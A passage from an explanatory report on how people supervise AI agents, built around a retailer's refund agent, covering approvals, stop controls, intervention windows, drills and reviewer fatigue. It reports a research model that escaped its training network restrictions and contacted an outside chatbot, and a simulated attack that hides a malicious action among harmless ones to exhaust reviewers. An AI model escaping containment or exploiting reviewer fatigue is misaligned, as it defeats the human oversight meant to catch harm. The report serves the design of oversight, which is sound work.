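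Permanent approvals are risky because a later command may resemble the approved one but do something more. For example, a developer may approve a command that fetches a page of documentation. If the agent later uses a similar command that also writes a file to the computer, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

A request at the refund desk might look like this:

| Item | What the operator sees |
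|---|---|
| Action | Refund £176 to the card that paid for the order |
| Why you are seeing this | The refund is above £150 |
| Evidence | Links to the customer's message, the photo, the order and the relevant clause of the returns policy |
| Not confirmed | Whether the coffee machine has come back to the warehouse |
| If you approve | The payment goes to the bank after 30 minutes. After that, we can only ask for the money back |
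| If you do nothing | The request expires at 4 p.m. and the customer gets no refund until somebody reviews the case |

The amount and the card should come directly from the payment system, because the agent's summary may differ from the payment it has prepared. The approval should apply only to that payment. If the agent later changes the amount to £186, it needs a new approval.

Sometimes nobody answers an approval request, because the operator is at lunch or the approval system has broken down. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default then, and also when an agent attempts a new kind of action for which the company has no approval rule. If the agent could go ahead after, say, ten minutes without a reply, its actions would go unchecked whenever nobody was watching.

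Refusing by default also has a drawback, because the customer with the broken coffee machine has to wait. The retailer can shorten the wait by sending an unanswered request to a colleague after 15 minutes. While the request is pending, the payment system should block every refund on that order so that the agent can't issue the refund another way.

### Approving a plan in advance

An operator can also approve the agent's whole plan before it starts, which means fewer interruptions later. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examined how users' involvement in planning and execution affected their trust and the results. The study had 248 participants and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulated environment.

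In a study by He and colleagues, involving users helped them repair flawed plans and correct mistakes during execution, which could improve the agents' performance. But it did not help users judge when to trust the result. The researchers suggest that plausible plans may have misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Involvement was also mentally demanding, made users less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse.

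The refund agent's plan would be nearly the same for every request, so an operator could approve it 2,000 times a day without learning that the agent had misread a photo.

Later research also suggests that many errors are not visible in a plan. In the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most comparisons of aquarium passes were wrong even though participants could edit the agent's plan. Wang and colleagues identified where the earliest error began in each of their 95 failed runs. It began in the definition of the task in 13 runs, and when an agent chose or revised a plan or action in 24. In the other 58 (61%), it began when an agent was carrying out a step or later, such as when interpreting a result or checking the work. Somebody who had approved the plan in advance would probably have missed most of these errors. Claude classified the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain.

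A person can instead approve limits in advance. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and how much it may pay in total. IMDA reports that secure hardware checks every action against these limits, and blocks and logs anything outside them. The director doesn't have to predict the agent's steps, but the limits won't catch an error that stays within them, such as a false expense claim below the cap.

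Ant International, a digital payments company, is testing a tool that lets staff describe an agent's procedure in plain language and confirm it before software turns it into code. The agent can then repeat that procedure. A retailer's returns manager could use a similar tool to review one procedure carefully, which is probably more useful than having operators glance at 2,000 plans.

### Alerts, pauses and stops

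Under the retailer's rules, most refunds go ahead without approval, so operators depend on alerts to find problems among them. IMDA recommends alerts for specific events, such as attempts to enter a forbidden system or too many repeated calls to one tool, and for statistically unusual behaviour. The deployer should decide in advance how each alert will be handled. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may have to halt the agent until a person has looked at it. After a catastrophic malfunction, the deployer may have to shut the agent down and switch to a substitute.

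An alert is useful only if somebody then corrects the error. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error remained even after something flagged a problem. For example, an agent might retry with the same wrong order number after an error message. An alert at the refund desk should therefore identify the case, give the reason for the alert, and recommend which button to press.

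| Control | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one request | That refund | The agent continues with other cases |
| Pause payments | New refunds | The agent may email customers that their money is on its way |
| Stop agent | New steps by the agent | Payments already at the bank go through |
| Withdraw a credential | Use of one system through that credential | The agent may have another way in |

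Pausing payments gives an operator time to find out whether a rise in refunds was caused by an error or by a faulty batch of coffee machines. Stopping the whole agent is safer if its emails depend on payments that are no longer going out. Before the agent resumes, it must reread the orders, because staff may have paid some refunds by hand in the meantime.

Withdrawing an agent's credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that give it access to other systems) can block its access even if the stop button fails. A payment system, for example, will then reject the agent's requests, but this takes effect immediately only if the system checks the agent's permission every time. ASD's ACSC describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over part of a customer-support system, and the agent can still use sensitive account functions because it relies on permissions that the system checked earlier.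 The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete.

The deployer also has to know what every credential the agent can access allows it to do. PocketOS did not know this. If the agent has started other agents to help with its task, they may have their own credentials and keep running after the first agent stops.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, used on the company's own research systems, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job may continue and blocks the request if it may not. The delay comes from a cache of earlier permission checks, and OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.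 If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software blocks all requests from the jobs it controls until the system is working again.

The 35-second figure also appears in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It applies to research jobs, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports, so a retailer can't assume that its own agent will stop as quickly. The figure measures only how long the model can continue to produce output, so a bank could still carry out a payment order that the agent sent one second before the stop.

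### What a stop leaves behind

To issue a refund, an agent may work across several systems to request the payment, mark the order as refunded and email the customer. If an operator stops the agent after the payment but before the order is updated, the order will look as if it hasn't been refunded, and a colleague may refund it again. If the agent sends the email first, stopping it before the payment can leave the customer with a promised refund that never arrives.

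Stopping the agent usually interrupts several cases at once. If 2,000 requests arrive evenly over ten hours and each takes three minutes, the agent is working on about ten at any moment. After a stop, somebody has to check each unfinished case by comparing the payment system, the order and the sent emails. This is much easier if the software keeps a list of these cases and the last completed step in each.

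Restoring data from a backup doesn't recall a payment or a message, because both have already left the retailer's systems. It can also cause new errors. Suppose the agent damages the order records at 11 a.m. and the IT desk restores the copy from 9 a.m. At 150 refunds an hour, the agent paid 300 refunds in those two hours, and the restored records don't show them. If the agent restarts and pays them all again, the retailer loses another £18,000.

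Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent can repeat actions it already completed, including payments, and that the software often has no record of which actions took effect. The retailer should therefore compare the restored orders with the bank's records before restarting the agent.

Engineers can also restore the agent's own state, such as its memory and plan, to an earlier point. This would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs, according to the same analysis. In 56 others, the error was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. If the refund agent has wrong instructions about sale goods, it will repeat the mistake after every restart until somebody corrects the instructions.

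Once a mistaken payment or message has gone out, the retailer can only try to make up for it with another action, such as asking for the money back or sending a correction. Engineers call this compensation. It may fail, and if a message gave a customer somebody else's address, a correction can't undo the disclosure.

While the agent is off, people have to do its work. If each request takes six minutes by hand, the five employees can handle 400 a day, a fifth of the usual number. So they need to know in advance which requests to handle first, such as those about injuries or large refunds, and what to tell everyone else.

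The retailer may be able to keep part of the agent running. ASD's ACSC recommends systems that can continue some functions when others fail. For example, the refund agent might still find orders and collect photos after losing its permission to pay refunds, as long as the fault doesn't affect those tasks.

Staff also have to remember how to do the work. Agents often take over the simple tasks that new employees learn from, and IMDA warns that a company may then have nobody who can carry out a critical process by hand. Employees who decide some refunds each week without the agent are likely to be better prepared than those who only review its decisions.

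### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time between the first visible sign of an error and the moment its harm can no longer be prevented. An operator can prevent the harm only if:

detection time + decision time + stopping time < intervention window

Detection time runs from the first visible sign of a problem until somebody notices it. Decision time is how long that person takes to decide what to do, and stopping time is how long the stop takes to work.

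Suppose the refund agent orders a refund of £48 instead of £8 for a tea set with one broken cup. Because the agent is known to make mistakes with tea sets, every tea set refund appears on an operator's list as soon as the agent orders it. The payment then waits 30 minutes before it goes to the bank. The same day, the agent writes an email to one customer that includes another customer's home address. The draft appears in the trace two seconds before the agent sends it.

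| | Overpaid tea set | Email with another customer's address |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention window | 30 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Detection | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Decision | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Stopping | 1 minute | 35 seconds |
| Total time needed | 17 minutes | 6 minutes 35 seconds |
| Outcome | The operator cancels the payment in time | The email has already gone |

A stopping time of 35 seconds would be too long even if the operator noticed the address and decided to act instantly. The retailer could hold emails for several minutes, have software block messages that contain somebody else's address, or prevent the agent from reading addresses it doesn't need.

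The operator can stop the tea set error only because the payment waits for 30 minutes. If payments went straight to the bank, the operator would still discover the error after 12 minutes, but could only ask for the money back. Card refunds often take several days to arrive, so few customers would notice an extra half hour.

An operator may have no chance to stop a silent error, because the first visible sign may be a complaint that arrives a week after the agent makes a payment.

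### Stop drills

In September 2026, an automatic shutdown failed at OpenAI. A research model had found a gap in the network restrictions of its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Even so, nobody shut the run down by hand until about two and a half hours after that.

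With the same delays and no waiting period for payments, the refund agent would pay about 420 refunds, worth £25,200, before it stopped. If the stop took 35 seconds after the acknowledgement, the agent would pay about 46, worth around £2,800. In the first case, nearly nine-tenths of the payments would be made after a person had acknowledged the alert. An operator who acknowledges an alert should therefore also have to confirm that the agent has stopped.

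ASD's ACSC recommends testing incident response plans regularly. For the refund desk, a manager could add a wrong refund to a test copy of the system without warning the operator, then time how long the operator takes to notice it, decide what to do and stop the agent. The manager should keep timing until the payment and email systems show no new activity, because a screen that says "stopped" may mean only that the stop command has been sent.

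The manager should repeat the drill with a broken stop button, so that the operator has to ask the IT desk to withdraw the payment credential. A drill on a late shift is also worthwhile, because fewer people are available to help. Operators need to know beforehand that they have the authority to stop the agent. Afterwards, the team should sort out the unfinished cases, handle some requests by hand and restart the agent, since these steps can also go wrong.

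The retailer can then replace the estimates in its plans with measured times. If stopping a payment takes 20 minutes instead of one, the operator will need 36 minutes to deal with the tea set error and will miss the 30-minute window. The retailer will then have to hold payments for longer, speed up the stop or require approval for every tea set refund.

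## Why supervisors stop noticing errors

An operator who passes a stop drill in the first week may miss the same error six months later. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions without enough checking. It can affect even the first case of the day. Approval fatigue builds up over a shift as requests keep coming. Loss of skill develops more slowly, as the agent does work that the operator used to do. A break may help a tired operator, but not one who has forgotten how the retailer treats sale goods.

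### From "Ironies of automation" to AI agents

Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of automation" in 1983, long before language models existed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises her argument that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on, and the less prepared the operator is when the system needs help. Staff at the refund desk get the cases the agent can't handle, which require more skill, but they get less practice on ordinary ones.

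Later research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described parts of this in more detail. People who move from doing a task to watching it lose situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what the system is doing. They are also more likely to agree with a machine's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Research on computer security found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times, as Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Let the Agent Do It?*

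Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents recreate these conditions. Users have to supervise the agent while getting their own task done. The agent produces more text than anyone can read and keeps asking for approval, so users turn to shortcuts, such as assuming that it will follow its stated plan. They add that users also get less practice at the work, and so become worse at judging the results.

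They also warn of a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careless approval even more likely.

Only some of their evidence comes from agents:

| Claim | Main evidence | From agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Users stop reading approval requests | Accounts by users and makers of programming agents | Yes |
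| Supervisors rely on shortcuts | Interviews with experienced developers | Yes |
| People trust fluent answers too much | Studies of chatbots | No |
| People lose skill and critical thinking | Studies of older automation, and of people who use AI for writing and similar tasks | No |
| Training on approvals makes this worse | An argument from known effects of training on user feedback | Nobody has observed it yet |

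The evidence on agents is mostly about attention in programmers. Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence for loss of skill from other technologies, and they describe no study that tested supervisors before and after months of working with an agent. They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Their reason is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect supervision to be harder, but it doesn't show that people don't get better at it.

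### Errors that people accept from the start

The 113 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) were US residents who did not work in the software industry, so they resemble the refund desk's staff more closely than programmers do. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

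One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action, and they allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. They took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

The 40% may overstate the error rate, because some participants may have welcomed a call to the airport. The day was also simulated, so a bad decision had no real consequences. Still, fatigue is an unlikely explanation after only 18 requests, and the screen described each action in plain language.

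Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger test that supports the same conclusion. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on a coding task with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

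Fatigue explains only a small part of the result. If testers had rejected 17% of the commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143 and still missed 874. Some may have trusted the agent, and others may not have understood the command or may not have cared, since the project wasn't theirs. Anthropic published the result to promote an automatic check that replaces these requests, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

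Operators can also miss errors because the approval request is unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the paper attributes the failure to a request that showed a command but not its effect on the files. Even an alert and sceptical operator can approve such a request by mistake.

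### How approval becomes a habit

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 announcement. Careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does, so the higher rejection rate may not be due to attention alone.

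Users' settings are better evidence that they want to avoid permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In 80 of the 290 file reports, users had turned on automatic approval, which they saw as the alternative to answering hundreds of requests per session.

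Salerno and colleagues asked programmers and other software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, because people tend to underreport this. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

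Respondents' attention also depended on the type of request. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. This is a sensible way to save effort, but a wrong £48 refund in a queue of similar refunds would get the least attention.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined what reviewers did rather than what they said. It covered 11,429 reviews, made over about seven months in 2025, by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in public software projects. The share of changes approved rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews and their latest tenth.

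Two findings from Yu and colleagues make habit a more likely explanation for the rise in approval rates than improvement in the agents. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, however, so the agents may still have improved.

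Experienced users of Claude Code let more sessions run without manual approval than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, though The Decoder stresses that the increase is small. Neither trend shows whether users interrupt the agent at the right moments.

### Why more requests can make an agent less safe

If attention runs out, a harmless request can use up attention that a dangerous one needed. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with software, called a guard, that gives each proposed action a risk score and sends the riskier ones to a person. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, is

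r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests the person has reviewed and C is their capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything up to the 25th request. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request, to 80% at the 35th and 20% at the 65th, and stays there.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a programming agent might take. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through.

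| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send to the reviewer | Danger getting through at that share | Danger getting through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The refund desk example shows why safety is highest in the middle. Suppose one employee's 400 daily cases include five wrong refunds. The guard ranks two of them among the ten riskiest cases and all five among the 25 riskiest. The employee has the capacity to review 25 cases, and the wrong refunds appear at random points in the queue.

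| Cases the guard sends | Wrong refunds among them | Wrong refunds the employee catches, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 80 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 5 | 1.4 |

An employee who is sent ten cases never sees three of the five wrong refunds. Sending 400 cases puts all five in front of the employee, but most arrive after the employee has stopped reading properly.

The peak also depends on the guard ranking cases better than chance. If the guard picked cases at random, sending more of them to the reviewer would always catch more errors, because the assumed reviewer never falls below 20%.

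The result comes from a simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and acknowledges that the peak follows directly from that assumption. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, even after a rest. Turan also decided which actions counted as dangerous, and three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately on which ones did (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

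The best shares in the first table do not apply to a retailer. The safest share was so high because two-thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. It would be much lower at a refund desk with few errors and a good guard. Anthropic's test gives some support to the falling curve, since testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, but even fresh reviewers missed many of them.

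Someone could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the malicious action got through 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster could try the same on the refund desk by hiding a fraudulent request behind a burst of odd but valid ones.

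### How much review a reliability target requires

Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much human review a given level of reliability would require. They used 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Sixteen agents answered each question and stated their confidence. Answers below a chosen confidence level would go to a clinician.

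The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To show that the model and clinician together met a 76% accuracy target, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five distinct confidence levels and could meet the target only if a clinician reviewed every answer.

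Chatrath and colleagues measured the agents' accuracy, but no clinician reviewed any cases. They assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end with the right answer, and calculated that the arrangement would still meet its target if this figure fell to about 68% for Sonnet 5 or 81% for GPT-5.4. If half of the reviewed answers were wrong, a reviewer who kept every right answer and corrected 40% of the wrong ones would reach 70%, which would be enough for Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.4.

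The share of cases that need review rises quickly with higher targets. At a target of 85%, more than 90% of each agent's cases needed review, and no arrangement could exceed the assumed 90%.

If the retailer sends 20% of its 2,000 requests to a person, staff have 400 reviews a day. These take 13.3 hours at two minutes each, which is a third of the team's 40 hours, or 3.3 hours at thirty seconds each. The table also includes the four minutes a full check takes and the two review rates from the clinical study.

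| Share sent to staff | Reviews a day | Hours at 30 seconds each | Hours at 2 minutes each | Hours at 4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| 29.6% | 592 | 4.9 | 19.7 | 39.5 |
| 39.2% | 784 | 6.5 | 26.1 | 52.3 |

If a manager budgets thirty seconds per case, an employee can read the agent's summary but can't open the order, look at the photo and check the payment system. When 20% of cases are reviewed, each employee also has 80 reviews a day. Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in 20 after 50 requests. The employee's attention may fall more slowly than theirs did, because the reviews are spread over a whole shift.

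### Loss of skill

Evidence on how AI affects skill comes mostly from people who use AI to do a task, not from people who supervise an agent. In the best-known field study, experienced doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced AI assistance and 22.4% afterward.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections to this study. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. It did not report how long doctors spent looking for growths during each examination. Other measures, such as the number of adenomas per procedure, did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. The study is a reason for concern but doesn't settle the question.

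Experiments give clearer evidence of short-term effects. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 participants answered reading-comprehension questions, and about half of the participants had AI help. Everyone then worked without AI. Those who had used it answered 76% of the final three questions correctly, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more of them.

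*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked a simulated AI for help did worse after the AI was removed. They may have asked because they found the puzzles harder, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the help caused the difference.

New employees face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI did not finish significantly faster. They also understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults in it, especially if they had used the AI passively. Much of an agent supervisor's job is reading work and finding faults in it.

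The retailer's five employees all learned to decide refunds before the retailer started using the agent. Someone who joins next year may only ever see requests with the agent's decision already attached. The experiments suggest that this employee would find it harder to judge a tea set refund independently, although nobody has tested this over months of working with agents.

### How to measure whether supervision still works

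Deployers can look for these changes by tracking how often staff override the agent, how long they take, and how many planted errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues list all three measures but warn that they are a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could also use to judge staff. Staff who know that a number affects their pay may also start trying to improve that number instead of looking for errors.

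An override rate depends on both how many errors the agent makes and what share of them reviewers catch. Suppose 20 of the 400 requests sent to staff each day contain a wrong decision, and staff catch eight. If overrides then fall to four a day, the agent may be making half as many mistakes, or staff may be catching half as many. Overrides could also stay at eight a day while both change, if the agent made only eight mistakes and staff caught them all. A high rate doesn't prove good supervision either, because staff may be rejecting correct refunds.

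Response times are just as ambiguous. In the study of code reviews, the typical time from submitting a change to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. Yu and colleagues think that changes waited longer in the queue but reviewers inspected them less actively. A retailer that measures the time from request to decision could likewise mistake a backlog for careful work. The time a case is open on the screen is a better measure, although the employee may be on the phone during that time. An employee who decides quickly may be careless or may know the returns policy very well.

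Planted errors measure attention more directly, because the manager knows the right answer. The results can still be misleading if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or if staff learn to recognize them. Staff may also be unusually alert if errors are much more common in the test than in real work. Each planted error also adds a case to the queue, and that case needs a block in the payment system so that nobody pays it by accident.

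Even a full week of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. At two per employee per day, the team gets 50, and if staff catch 20 of them, their true detection rate could be from 26% to 55%. A fall from 40% to 30% would be hard to detect from one week to the next, and results for a single employee would be even less certain.

The measures are more informative together. If staff override the agent less often but still catch as many planted errors, the agent has probably improved. If they also catch fewer planted errors, they have probably become less attentive. A second person can then recheck a sample of approved refunds to see how many errors are getting through.

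### What might help

Whether sending supervisors fewer requests helps depends on how the actions they no longer review are handled. Yan compared people who decided every action with two other groups. In one, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the others to the person. In the other, people wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

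| | Average requests per person | Blocked actions that went beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| AI model decides some | 10.0 | 54% |
| Person's own rules decide some | 10.9 | 40% |

In Yan's study, the people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They then approved two-thirds of the requests that went beyond the task. They felt about as much in control as the other groups, so a manager can't rely on operators' sense of control. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show which feature caused the difference. Some later participants were also placed directly in the rules group rather than assigned at random.

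In Anthropic's own test, its automatic check did much better than people, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so a person who reads requests as they did would add little protection beyond the check. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, the check missed 17%, usually because it wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

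Better approval screens can also make the remaining requests easier to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested different screens and found that most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers the relevant evidence. Adding a summary of the action's consequences was associated with a further fall and faster decisions, though the size of this effect was very uncertain. The paper also warns that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it is meant to prevent, and nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would catch one.

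Mitchell and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both recommend rotating staff, but neither tested it. Based on Anthropic's figures, even a break that fully restored the testers' attention would only bring them back to catching about 17% of dangerous commands. Moving an employee from the refund agent to another agent may also help less than having them answer customers directly for an hour. In the code review study, people who reviewed the work of several agents became more lenient towards most of them by similar amounts, although the sample was small.

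Managers can also reduce the incentives for staff to skip careful checks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets that reward volume and not assigning supervision to people who benefit when the agent's work is approved. An employee whose bonus depends on closing 80 cases a day has a reason not to check the payment system. This advice is plausible, but they give no experiment with agents to support it.

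Regular practice without the agent is the most direct response to loss of skill, and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend it. Again, there is no direct evidence from people who supervise agents. The closest experiments changed how people use an AI assistant. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of the work to the assistant when feedback prompted them to reflect on their own thinking. It also cites research in which assistants that gave guidance instead of answers prevented a loss of performance, but the people who used them did no better than people who had worked without AI.

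At the refund desk, each employee could decide 20 requests a week before seeing the agent's decision. At six minutes per request, this takes two hours per person, or ten hours for the team. When the decisions differ, a colleague checks which one follows the returns policy. Some checks will show that the employee has forgotten a rule, and others will reveal a wrong refund that nobody would otherwise have looked at.

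## When an agent should not run because nobody can supervise it

If a retailer has improved its screens, training and stop controls and its operators still miss serious errors, it has to decide whether the agent should run at all. The right decision depends on how much harm the agent can do and what besides supervision could prevent it.

### The argument in steps

1. Agents make errors that testing did not reveal.
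2. Some of these errors cause serious harm unless something stops them.
3. The deployer relies on people to stop them.
4. Those people do not know enough about the agent, cannot see what it does, cannot control it or cannot intervene in time.
5. Nothing therefore stands between the error and the harm.
6. If the likely harm outweighs the benefit, the agent should not run.

The claim about testing is well supported. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents are built to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. If the refund agent had five options at each of its ten steps, it could take nearly 9.8 million routes through a request. Many of these routes would be effectively the same, but a test on several hundred old requests would still cover very few of them.

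The assumption that people are the only safeguard is easier to dispute, because a payment system that blocks refunds above £200 works even if nobody is watching. The conclusion that an agent should not run without supervision also depends on a comparison of harm and benefit, which many discussions of supervision leave out.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter account of what a supervisor needs. The person must have the power to change what the system does or what follows from it, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. The first two conditions largely overlap with those from Passi and Singh. The other two explain why good equipment may not be enough, since an operator with a clear screen and a working stop button may be too bored to pay attention, or may earn a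 bonus for closing cases quickly.

Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. Examples include pressing a stop button that doesn't work and filing reports that the workplace routinely ignores.

### Why a powerless supervisor can be worse than none

A supervisor who can't stop a payment can make the refund agent more dangerous than it would be with no supervisor, because its managers rely on a check that doesn't work. They may raise the payment limit or test new instructions less carefully. If they knew that nobody was supervising the agent, they would know that they had to limit it in other ways.

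Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that human oversight gives government officials a false sense of security about flawed software and shifts the blame for failures to the staff who use it.

In one of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but holds the police leadership and the software companies mainly responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

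According to Sterz and colleagues, a supervisor who lacks the necessary power, knowledge or self-control isn't morally responsible for the outcome. An employer that appoints such a person doesn't have a working safeguard and can't fairly blame the supervisor if something goes wrong.

However, the damage depends on other people relying on the supervisor. Green uses cases to show that officials and courts do rely on supervisors, but doesn't measure how much more risk they accept as a result.

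### Green's proposal: evidence before use

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by software, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. None required anyone to test beforehand whether people could oversee the algorithm.

Green's proposal has two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. Green would assume that oversight is ineffective until evidence shows otherwise.

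Researchers would gather the evidence by first observing in a laboratory experiment how members of the public use the algorithm, which is quick and cheap, and then repeating the experiment with the officials who would use it at work. The agency would monitor those officials after adopting the algorithm. If people often need to override an algorithm because nobody trusts it, Green advises improving it or no longer using it.

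Green also finds a contradiction in some demands for oversight. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score that can't change any decision has no purpose. A retailer would face a similar problem if it asked staff to decide every refund from scratch before accepting the agent's decision, because the agent would save no work.

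Sterz and colleagues take a more hopeful view of the evidence, calling it mixed. They cite studies in which operators did find errors in automated systems, and designs that help people and software work together. In one design, the software produces a set of possible answers that is very likely to include the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software decides alone; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Limiting people's choices this way made decisions more accurate on some tasks.

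Green's evidence also comes mostly from algorithms that make predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge can't look up. Refund decisions should be easier to check because the operator can open the order and count the days since delivery. However, an agent makes many more decisions and can act on them before anyone checks them.

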